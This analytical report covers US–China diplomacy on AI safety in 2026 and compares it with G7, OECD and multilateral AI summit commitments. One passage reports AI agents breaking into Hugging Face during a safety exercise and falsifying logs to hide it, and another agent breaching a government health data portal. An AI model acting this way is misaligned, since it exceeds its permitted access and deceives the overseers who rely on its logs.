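| Beijing summit, 14–15 May 2026 | Bessent: the two countries will talk and draw up a protocol | Constructive exchanges on AI | Bessent's promise was spoken | No published protocol |
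| Chinese confirmation, May | Nothing new | The presidents agreed on a dialogue between governments | Yes, by Beijing | Planning for talks in September |
| New York talks, 20 September | Agreement on a dialogue; a US proposal for alerts | The two sides held their first AI dialogue | Separate statements, with no joint text | Both measures appeared in the summit results |
| White House summit, 24 September | Trump: leave SI "exactly where it is" | Xi: keep AI under human control | A post and public remarks | The two texts published over the next two days |
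| Fact sheet and Chinese statement, 25–26 September | SI Dialogue, next meeting by November; a channel for incidents | AI dialogue, next round in November; a channel for incidents | Yes, in two matching versions | No announced second round by early December |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November | The dialogue will cover testing and human judgement | Ambassador Xie: joint work on AI governance is indispensable | Prepared remarks, one side only | Officials prepared a second round |
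| Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump: guardrails "at least on a minimal basis" | Coordinate against AI safety risks; keep AI under human control | Only in China's own account | Each side's later remarks; no AI text |
| Trump's briefing, 20 November | "Joint guardrails" to come | No matching statement | No | No definition or timetable |
| Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | Humans must take part in military decisions | Only the general line on human control | No | No explanation of how it would work |

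The two governments put only their least demanding promises in writing, which were to talk and to have a line of communication open. Only American officials have described anything that might restrict an army or a company. Most of those accounts come from Bessent, including the protocol in May, the alert proposal in September, the testing agenda and the military rule. If he left office, or if Trump stopped listening to him, it would be hard to establish what the US government believed it had agreed to.

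Beijing's statements changed much less. Chinese officials confirmed the dialogue and the channel once they had accepted them, and Xi said in November roughly what he had said in September. Staying consistent is easy for him because "human control" doesn't commit China to anything specific.

### Trump's change of position

In September, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". When Bessent gave his speech in November, Reuters reported that Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Eight weeks after the September summit, Trump announced guardrails. NPR called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China.

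Trump's explanation was that the technology "may be too super". He had similarly told the other leaders at the APEC summit that "we have to watch it" and "we have to be careful", according to VOA. He didn't say what had happened since September to make him more worried.

NPR reported the announcement alongside two other developments, without claiming that either had caused it. Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director because of a growing number of technology outages in the United States, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited building of data centres. The Republicans did badly in those elections, but Wu Xinbo told Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

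Accidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are another possible explanation for Trump's change of language. VOA reported in October that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents give both governments an obvious reason to want an alert channel. They explain the timing of Trump's change less well, because the Hugging Face break-in happened in July and in late September he still opposed changing anything.

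Bessent may also have influenced Trump. He had been arguing for an arrangement with China since May, and his November speech came ten days before Trump's announcement. But he takes a harder line than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on selling chips to China, and Trump has acknowledged both men's views. No one has reported what Bessent told Trump in private, so his influence is a guess based on the order of events.

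The change is also smaller than the two quotations suggest. Trump was already speaking of guardrails on the flight home from Beijing in May, so his September post departed from what he had said before, and what he said in November partly returned to it. His officials kept working on the dialogue throughout.

Trump did not soften his opposition to regulation in general. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". At the 20 November briefing he then promoted building data centres and threatened penalties for companies that build them abroad. These positions are compatible with his support for guardrails if he objects to rules made by many countries, or imposed on American firms at home, but not to an understanding between two presidents. He used the phrase "the two of us" when describing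 the guardrails. On that reading, he has accepted limits, which he has not yet specified, in the one form that leaves him personally in charge of them.

### Whether the dialogue met

The deadline for the SI Dialogue was November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed the date as the 27th and that their teams had been working online and in person on the agenda and the list of participants. UDN did not name its source. The 27th was the Friday after Thanksgiving, an inconvenient date for the Americans.

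Neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place, though both usually publicise such contacts quickly. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry announced it on the 25th, according to the Global Times report *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The Chinese navy published an account of the Shanghai talks on the day they ended. The lack of an announcement about AI suggests that the meeting was postponed, although officials could have met privately. They could also decide to count conversations in Shenzhen as the promised round, since Bessent had said the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue.

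Trade friction was increasing. Two Chinese ministries had objected to the tighter American chip rules of 16 November. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners, including a 20 per cent rate for China. The next day, according to VOA, China's Commerce Ministry called for a return to dialogue and reserved the right to retaliate. This was the day before the reported AI meeting, and the ministry takes part in the trade mechanism under which the AI talks are held. There is no evidence that the tariffs caused a delay, but such conflicts become more likely when the same officials handle both trade and AI.

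A session held a few weeks late would matter little. It would matter more if the governments let the date pass without naming another, because the earlier dialogue ended that way.

The presidents' next chance to deal with this is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami, planned for 14 and 15 December 2026. Xi is due to attend and meet Trump there, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. In early December, The Korea Times still described the meeting as going ahead. The tariff truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, so trade will probably take up much of their time.

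## What summits of many leaders have produced on AI

Larger groups of leaders have published far more text on AI than the American and Chinese presidents have. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies plus the European Union, issued a code of conduct for AI companies in 2023. Four international AI summits since then have each produced at least one declaration. None of these texts legally binds a state, but two of them led companies to make promises specific enough for outsiders to check.

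### The Hiroshima code and the reports under it

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared. On 30 October they issued eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, summarises the actions, which include identifying risks, watching for weaknesses after release, securing models and reporting publicly. All the G7 governments endorsed the code, which is unsurprising because it is addressed to companies and is voluntary. China is not in the G7 and had no part in the drafting.

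At first nobody tracked which companies followed the code. In March 2024 G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, asked for a way to monitor it, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, took on the job. Twenty organisations tested a questionnaire that summer, and the OECD opened it to everyone on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen developers that had committed to answer it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All thirteen answered in 2025, although Amazon's report did not appear until the end of October, six months after the deadline.

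The second round has gone less well. When the OECD launched a revised questionnaire in May 2026, about 55 organisations, listed in OECD (2026), pledged to complete it. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a new report on the OECD's public list. Those that had not reported included Mistral AI, the leading French developer, and Amazon and SoftBank, which had both reported in 2025. They may still do so, because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

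The total still rose, from 25 reports in 2025 to 35 in 2026, because other organisations joined, many of them far from the frontier of AI development. The OECD had simplified the questionnaire partly to attract small and medium-sized firms. The list now includes the Paris transport operator RATP and an online marketplace for freelancers. A Korean preparatory school reported in both rounds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again. No report is listed under the name of Meta or xAI, and none comes from a Chinese company. No organisation based in Britain or Italy has filed one, though both countries belong to the G7 and the reporting system was set up under Italy's presidency.

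Each report is a company's own description of its practices. The OECD does not review or verify the contents, and it warns that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the OECD's analysis of the first round found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, but this finding rests on what the organisations wrote. Reporting may still help a company internally, since a manager who has to describe the procedure for handling incidents will notice if there isn't one. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* records that participants reported internal benefits.

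CAIDP welcomed the reports but told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. At their summit in Kananaskis, Canada, that month, the leaders instead issued a statement on AI for prosperity and a plan to help businesses adopt the technology. The Hiroshima process was meant to build trust.

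### Four AI summits

The separate series of AI summits began in Britain in November 2023 and had a wider membership from the start.

| Summit | Who came | Text | Who did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The British and Italian prime ministers, the US vice-president, the president of the European Commission and a Chinese vice-minister | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power refused |
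| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders by video, with South Korea and Britain presiding; ministers in person | Leaders' declaration: ten countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China, which took part in the ministers' session |
| Paris, February 2025 | The French president and Indian prime minister as hosts, the US vice-president and a Chinese vice-premier | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 signatories | The United States and Britain |
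| New Delhi, February 2026 | The Indian prime minister as host, with the French and Brazilian presidents among the guests | New Delhi declaration: more than 80 countries | No major AI power refused |

The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed it, which was the summit's main achievement. But the declaration committed them to little beyond more research and meetings. On the second day, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gathered a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China. This group reached a more practical agreement that governments should help test new models before release.

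In Seoul, ministers promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. That threshold would have been the closest any of these meetings had come to defining a guardrail. China did not sign the ministers' statement and gave no detailed public explanation. The leaders' declaration backed a network of national institutes that test AI models.

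Governments never set the thresholds. The Paris statement contained no agreed limits and dealt mainly with access to AI, its energy use and its effect on jobs. The British government said it refused to sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The United States objected for almost the opposite reason. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Since the text imposed no regulations, the United States was probably rejecting the idea of international rules rather than any particular wording.

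A year later the United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, along with China, but the US delegation said it rejected global governance of AI. The United States could do both because the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no binding commitments.

The summits' names changed along with their subject. The first was an AI Safety Summit, the third an AI Action Summit and the fourth an AI Impact Summit. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion across the EU. In New Delhi, two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, each presented plans to spend $100 billion or more on data centres and related infrastructure. There are respectable reasons for this shift. Most countries have no frontier laboratory, and their governments worry more about missing the benefits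 of AI than about losing control of a model someone else is training. Once the hosts invited many of those governments, the agenda was bound to move towards their concerns. But leaders who are courting data-centre investors also have little reason to propose limits on those investors' customers at the same summit.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The most precise text of the summit series came from companies. In Seoul, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it would test whether a model had reached them, and describe what it would do as a model approached one. Each company also promised "not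 to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

A reader can check much of this, including whether a company published a document by the deadline and whether the document contains thresholds. In 2025 METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. All the leading American developers had one, though xAI met the deadline only with a draft. METR's count did not include Zhipu AI, the other Chinese signatories or Mistral AI.

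Reviewers rated the twelve companies' frameworks poorly. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored them between 8 and 35 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It calculated that a company copying the best existing practice from each of its competitors would score only 52 per cent. Few of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or named a capability that would make them stop development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, graded seven leading developers in the summer of 2025 and gave none of them more than a D for plans to keep control of very capable systems.

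SaferAI's standard is demanding. Aviation can estimate its risks from decades of accidents, but nobody has comparable data on an AI system that escapes control. The missing stopping points are harder to excuse, because the companies had promised them. The Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could comply by choosing vague ones.

Even so, the commitments had more effect than any of the governments' declarations. Several companies wrote their first framework in the weeks before the Paris deadline. Since January 2026, California law has also required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Legislators found this easier to require because most of the leading companies already had one.

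### How researchers score leaders' promises

Two research groups at the University of Toronto check whether G7 and G20 governments do what their leaders promise. The G20 is larger and also includes China, India, Russia and Brazil. After each summit, the researchers choose some commitments from the leaders' texts, including some on AI and digital policy, and follow each member's actions until the next summit. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 if it does nothing or acts against the commitment.

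The groups then average the members' scores and often convert the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent, 0 becomes 50 per cent and +1 becomes 100 per cent. If five of the G7's eight members, counting the EU, comply fully with a commitment, two comply partly and one fails, the average is +0.5, or 75 per cent. Over the long run, both clubs have averaged somewhat over 70 per cent across all subjects.

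These scores don't measure how hard a promise was to keep. In Kananaskis the leaders wrote that they "plan to build on progress" under earlier presidencies and use the results of the Hiroshima process "to foster trust". A government could satisfy that by holding a workshop and issuing a press release, and it would score +1. A commitment to stop companies releasing models above a stated level of risk would be much harder to keep, and a government that got halfway to meeting it would score 0.

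The choice of verb in a commitment can decide its score. In October 2024, G7 ministers committed to advancing the Hiroshima reporting framework by the end of the year. The OECD opened it on 7 February 2025, more than five weeks after that deadline, but the ministers could say they had kept their word because they had promised only to advance the framework, not to launch it. A high score on an AI commitment is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless the commitment was demanding.

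### Smaller meetings: Paris and Shenzhen

A meeting of only two leaders also produced a vague text, which suggests that the number of governments may not be the main reason these texts are vague. During Xi's state visit to Paris in May 2024, he and Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. It supported safe and trustworthy AI, international cooperation and a central role for the United Nations, but it set no limit on any AI system. Its firmest parts concerned attendance, as China said it was ready to take part in the summit France was planning. China did take part, and it signed the Paris statement. France and China had less to argue about than the United States and China do, though they also had less reason to negotiate limits with each other.

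The meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen was the first between the leaders of the three countries. Their full declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear weapons, UN reform and fuel supplies, among other subjects. The leaders also agreed that the International Criminal Court, which has had a warrant out for Putin since 2023, must not abuse its jurisdiction. NPR's assessment, carried by KJZZ, that the meeting produced only more talks on nuclear risks is fair about how little the leaders settled, but it leaves out the other subjects in the declaration.

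The leaders discussed AI, although the declaration doesn't mention it. Putin told reporters that the three had talked about its opportunities and threats, and that "on the whole" everyone agreed that some uses needed attention so that they would not endanger security. *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Prime, has a headline announcing that the leaders agreed on the safe use of AI. Putin's words don't support that, because he named no use of AI and no measure against one. He was also giving his own spoken summary of a conversation that lasted an hour and a half and covered several wars.

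In their nuclear point, the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which their countries had already said with Britain and France in January 2022. They did not include the sentence about human control that Biden and Xi published in Lima, though it would have fit there. Putin's presence may have made it harder to include, given the Russian opposition to such language that Sullivan described. There is no public evidence that anyone proposed it.

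### What a larger group adds

The Shenzhen meeting also shows why governments hold large summits. It unnerved smaller countries, which feared that three powerful men wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). A declaration by 80 governments does not raise that fear. It is also useful for enforcement, because countries without a frontier laboratory still host data centres, buy AI systems and investigate crimes committed with them. Their officials have more reason to help enforce a rule if their own government had a say in it.

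Each additional signatory can also ask for a sentence to be removed. At Bletchley, 28 countries agreed that AI might be catastrophic, but only a smaller group agreed to test it. Limiting the number of participants isn't enough to produce a precise agreement, since the French–Chinese declaration and the Shenzhen meeting were as vague on AI as the New Delhi declaration. The Seoul commitments were more precise mainly because the signatories were making promises about their own products. Governments could be equally precise about their own armed forces, which they control, but the AI summits largely left out military uses.

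The G20 brings the American and Chinese presidents together with the leaders of most large economies, and its leaders welcomed a set of AI principles in Osaka in 2019. But at a preparatory meeting in June 2026, American negotiators pressed to narrow the agenda for the Miami summit to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". Two delegates described this to Patrick (2026) for the South China Morning Post report *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’: sources*, and one said the Americans were treating the summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi". AI was not on the proposed agenda, though Trump had not yet announced his joint guardrails with Xi.

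## The case for settling AI risks between leaders first

People who want the American and Chinese presidents to settle the main AI risks first argue that a president can do things no minister or diplomat can. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), published a month before Biden met Xi at Woodside. The paper called on the two presidents to discuss AI in private. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. They would then appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to inform their next conversation.

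Kissinger and Allison argued that only two countries could train the most advanced models, so their leaders could agree on limits between themselves until others caught up. They expected a pause on AI development, a ban or a global regulator to fail, because each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. In 1946 the United States proposed handing its atomic weapons to a UN authority, and the Soviet Union refused. Washington and Moscow later had more success with narrower shared dangers. For example, each wanted the other to keep its warheads away from terrorists, so they told each other how they guarded their own.

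The two men also wanted formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI, and eventually an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, because they did not think leaders' talks would be enough. Their disagreement with people who want a treaty is therefore mostly about what should come first.

Bessent's version depends more on American strength, and he sees talks between the two leading powers partly as a way to spread American rules. In his November speech, reported by The Straits Times, he said that new kinds of risk management would be needed as AI advanced, and that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. In May he had said more bluntly that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

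Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three research assistants at its AI governance centre in Shanghai, quotes that remark as evidence of a contest over norms. It still argues for dialogue led by heads of government. The researchers think the May summit mattered because the leaders began to develop a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and kept talking, even though they resolved none of their main differences. With the two presidents personally driving the agenda, AI became a question of strategic stability as well as a commercial rivalry. The researchers consider comprehensive cooperation out of reach for now and think this makes regular talks more valuable. This claim is modest but hard to test, because any summit that leads to another meeting would count as a success.

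### What only a president can do

If an official makes a promise about AI, another ministry may block it, but a president can overrule ministries that disagree. Washington is divided over selling chips to China, and Beijing over buying them. In the Stanford-hosted DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that China's top AI firms want Nvidia's H200 chips, while security officials fear the country will come to depend on them. Paul Triolo, of the same institute, thinks the truce will stay fragile unless both presidents restrain the hardliners at home.

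The May summit shows how this can work on a subject close to AI. The presidents agreed to set up a Board of Investment, with Bessent as the American chair. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China expects the board to give the Treasury more say over which Chinese investments count as sensitive, and to give less to agencies that are quicker to reject them. Bessent has said the board would keep non-sensitive deals away from the committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. If Combs is right, the presidents will have shifted power between American agencies by creating a new body. They could do the same for AI, although so far they have left the subject with their trade teams.

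Presidents can also trade a concession on one subject for one on another, which officials usually can't do. In Geneva, for example, the American delegates would not bargain over export controls. Trump and Xi are negotiating over tariffs, soybeans, rare earths and chips at the same time. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests for the September summit. The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of whether each side is sincere about AI talks.

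There is no public evidence that the presidents have made such a trade over AI safety. During the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. But American rules required a share of the revenue to go to the US government and the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by 25 May, when the Fudan researchers wrote. On the way home, Trump first told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up", then said that they had. Xi did not publicly promise anything on AI safety in return. In November Washington tightened the controls.

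Leaders can also act faster than treaty negotiators. Kissinger and Allison argued that AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations, and that restraints had to come before governments built the technology into their defences. A US president can make a political commitment in an afternoon, without the Senate approval that a treaty requires. A treaty can follow later. By Kissinger and Allison's account, the Americans and Soviets first agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. Their 1972 treaty on missile defences then included a rule against interfering with the satellites and other means that each used to check compliance.

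The record on AI doesn't support this argument very well. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons needed no ratification and still took more than a year. Skipping the Senate saves time only after officials have agreed on the wording, so it doesn't speed up negotiations or help them start.

Finally, a president can give people permission to talk. A scientist who describes a laboratory's safety tests to a rival power's officials could get into serious trouble unless someone senior has approved the conversation. That is why Kissinger and Allison wanted the presidents themselves to create the scientists' group.

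### Why approval from the top matters more in China

Both presidents command their armed forces, but power is more concentrated in Beijing. Xi leads the Communist Party and the state. He also chairs the party's Central Military Commission, which, rather than the defence ministry, commands the armed forces. None of the officials Beijing sent to Geneva could have promised anything about how the army would use AI. The Chinese army will follow a rule on military decisions only if it comes from Xi or from people he has told to negotiate it.

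American policy has more sources than Chinese policy. Congress can pass a law the president dislikes, and companies and former officials can float proposals to see how people react. A Chinese official who floated a concession to the United States would take a personal risk for little reward. It is safer to repeat the established position until the leadership changes it, which may be one reason the Chinese delegates in Geneva kept returning to export controls.

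The history of military contacts between the United States and China supports this view. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several regular military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. For more than a year American officers asked to resume them, but the talks restarted only after Xi agreed to this with Biden at Woodside.

But Xi's approval doesn't guarantee quick action. He authorised the AI talks at that same meeting, and officials then took six months to hold a single session. His approval also doesn't end the arguments among officials below him. Lee writes that Beijing slowed earlier H200 purchases while officials debated them, and that the number of chips China actually lets in will show which camp is winning. An American negotiator who has Xi's general approval may still have to deal with a ministry that would prefer the project to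 fail.

### What leaders learn by meeting

Leaders could do all this by letter or telephone. The argument for meeting in person is that a leader can judge a rival's sincerity better face to face, but political scientists disagree about whether that is true.

Sceptics give little weight to what leaders say in such meetings, because a leader who intends to cheat has every reason to sound sincere. *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, an article from William & Mary, where the political scientist Marcus Holmes teaches, adds that leaders change their minds and governments fall. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, draws on neuroscience to answer the sceptics. He theorises that the brain has a mirror system, which simulates what another person is doing and feeling, and that this helps a leader grasp a counterpart's intentions in a way that written messages can't.

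The theory explains why meetings might work, but not how often they do. Neuroscientists first found mirror neurons in monkeys and still dispute how much these neurons explain about human understanding. In a review of Holmes's later book, de Posch (2018) notes that theorists have neglected diplomacy partly because most of the evidence comes from insiders' personal reflections, which are hard to generalise from. Trump and Xi also speak through interpreters, which probably makes it harder for them to read each other.

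*The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo, 2012) found that leaders rely heavily on their personal impressions of each other, as well as on costly signals, to judge sincerity. Costly signals, which scholars had concentrated on until then, are actions that a dishonest government would find too damaging to fake, such as withdrawing troops. The paper studied how the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain judged Germany in the late 1930s and how US president Ronald Reagan judged the Soviet Union in the late 1980s.

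Their cases show that this can go badly. After his first meeting with Adolf Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied upon once he had given his word. Six months later German troops occupied Prague. Reagan came to trust the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and was largely right to do so. Hall and Yarhi-Milo also discuss the Vienna summit of 1961, which deepened the mistrust between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. Many historians think Khrushchev left Vienna believing that Kennedy was weak, and the following year he sent nuclear missiles to Cuba.

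A few chosen cases can show that impressions influence leaders, but not how often the impressions are accurate. This matters for the claim that Trump and Xi agreed on human control of military AI. If Trump came away convinced that Xi meant it, that is some evidence about American policy, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese army will do.

*The psychological logic of peace summits* (2017) compares two Middle East summits at Camp David, one that succeeded in 1978 and one that failed in 2000. It attributes the difference partly to empathy between the negotiators, which a skilled mediator can help build. With only two summits, it is hard to separate the effect of empathy from that of other differences. In 1978 Egypt and Israel were bargaining mainly over the Sinai desert, while in 2000 the Israelis and Palestinians had to deal with Jerusalem and refugees. Trump and Xi also have no mediator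 to help build empathy between them.

Studies of large numbers of visits avoid the problem of chosen cases, but they measure other outcomes. Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, examined meetings between US presidents and foreign leaders from 1960 to 2013. They estimate that a visit cut the foreign leader's risk of losing office by 50 to 70 per cent, after accounting for public signs of how secure that leader already was. They argue that a president wouldn't spend time on someone about to fall, so a visit discourages the leader's domestic opponents from trying to remove him. Leaders who received visits tended to vote with the United States at the United Nations or buy more American goods in return.

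This gives some support to the idea that leaders can trade across subjects, because a leader may make concessions to get the visit itself. In 1978 the British government advised the Queen that a state visit was a "mandatory" part of an arms deal with Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. Xi has less need of the political help a visit gives, since no domestic rival visibly threatens him. Malis and Smith also doubt that a conversation between leaders is the most efficient way to reach a particular policy goal, because their specialists know much more.

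Chen (2023) collected data on visits between China and 170 countries by officials of vice-minister rank or above from 1978 to 2014. *The Contagion of Foreign Policy Convergence* reports that countries Chinese leaders visited moved closer to China in foreign policy, and so did their neighbours. Chen's statistical models account for neighbouring countries' influence on each other. But Chinese leaders may choose to visit governments that are already moving closer to China, and a small country that wants Chinese investment has more reason to adjust than the United States does.

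Dartmouth's *Study* (2021) describes the study with the cleanest design, which measured public opinion. The researchers used Gallup surveys that happened to be under way when a foreign leader arrived, and compared people interviewed just before the visit with people interviewed just after it began. Chance largely decided who was in each group, so the visit probably caused the difference between them. Across 86 visits, approval of the visiting leader rose by about two percentage points. A friendlier public might make an agreement easier to defend at home, but the study did not test that.

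The case for starting with talks between leaders needs evidence that rivals who meet are more likely to agree on limits to a dangerous technology, and then to keep them. None of these studies measures either. In *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly*, Moyer, Meisel and colleagues (2025) write that a lack of research on leaders' travel has made it hard to understand how visits affect outcomes such as conflict between states. They have published the first global dataset of such trips, which may help researchers study those effects.

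### Did the May summit open the way for experts?

The events of 2026 give limited support to the view that officials need leaders to act first. The two governments had gone two years without official AI talks when Trump and Xi met in May and agreed to a dialogue. Their officials met in New York four months later.

The Fudan researchers report that the two countries' trade teams were already discussing AI before the summit, so the presidents may only have approved what their officials had begun. Defenders of summits can answer that the teams were talking because a summit was coming. The timing in September fits that answer, since the New York meeting took place four days before Xi arrived at the White House. But that answer suggests the presidents helped mainly by giving officials a deadline, which requires much less of a leader than overruling ministries or striking bargains.

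Trump also did not seem to be pushing his officials forward. Two days after Bessent proposed incident notices, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. The permission Trump gave in May may have still held despite his speeches, or Bessent may have been setting the policy and Trump letting him.

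A more serious objection is that AI itself forced the two governments to talk, and that frightened officials would have talked even without a summit. The governments agreed to talks in May 2026, a month after Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do. Lee thinks the model's limited release was at least part of the reason for the momentum before the summit. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or an excuse to restrict China's access, but then began to worry that such systems could expose their own telecom networks and infrastructure.

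Supporters of leader-level talks reply that fear can drive rivals apart just as easily. Before the May summit, the White House accused actors, mainly Chinese, of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own systems on the models' answers. A House committee advanced a bill to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. On the day the talks opened, Anthropic, whose model had caused much of the alarm, warned in a report of loopholes in the chip controls. All of these were responses to the growing power of AI, and none included a call for talks with Beijing. The decision to hold talks alongside U.S. restrictions belonged to the president in both capitals.

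OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two months after the presidents agreed to a dialogue, so the break-in cannot have caused that decision. It may have changed what the officials discussed, though. In May Bessent was talking about keeping models away from criminals and terrorists, and by September he was proposing that governments tell each other about incidents. The most plausible explanation is that Mythos gave both presidents a reason to approve talks, and later accidents gave their officials something specific to propose.

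By early December, neither government had announced the second round of talks that both had promised. Under either explanation, November should have been a good time to arrange it, because the accidents were recent and the presidents had just met in Shenzhen.

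## The case against relying on leaders' talks

Critics give conflicting reasons for not relying on talks between the American and Chinese presidents for AI safety, though few want the talks to stop. Some Americans think the talks help China catch up, while some Chinese commentators think they help the United States stay ahead. Some campaigners for limits on AI worry that both governments will accept vague statements instead.

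### American critics

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who saw some value in the September results, expects little good faith from Beijing. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls, which he considers the only way to change China's calculations. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he takes this position because he thinks China sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap.

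Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, doubts that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify will constrain China. He wants Washington to reject any agreement that weakens controls on chips or the machines that make them. He also cites an estimate that the United States has only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If that is right, delay favours China. The Los Angeles Times reported in *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026) that, before the September summit, senior American officials also doubted that guardrails could be verified.

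The best evidence that leaders' talks weaken export controls comes from Busan in 2025. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) reported that China paused its controls on rare-earth magnets in exchange for an American promise to roll back an expansion of curbs on Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, then suspended a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed firms for a year. However, Washington made that concession in return for minerals rather than promises about AI safety.

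Two months after the Busan meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Its conditions, published in the Federal Register, capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The timing alone doesn't show that the meeting led to this change.

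The AI talks of 2026 fit the criticism less well. In September the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had taken all national security export controls "off the table" (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026). *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* (Stan, 2026) also reported that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200 chips Washington had licensed. Beijing may want better chips or fewer conditions, but it was not using the talks to get as many chips as it could.

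### Chinese critics

Before the September talks, Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted that they would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on access to technology. Asia Times (2026) also reports his view that Washington wants global AI rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. He thought Trump was being friendly to help his party in the midterm elections in early November, and that containment would become more obvious afterwards. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November. Chen got the timing right, although a scandal at Nvidia is another possible reason for it.

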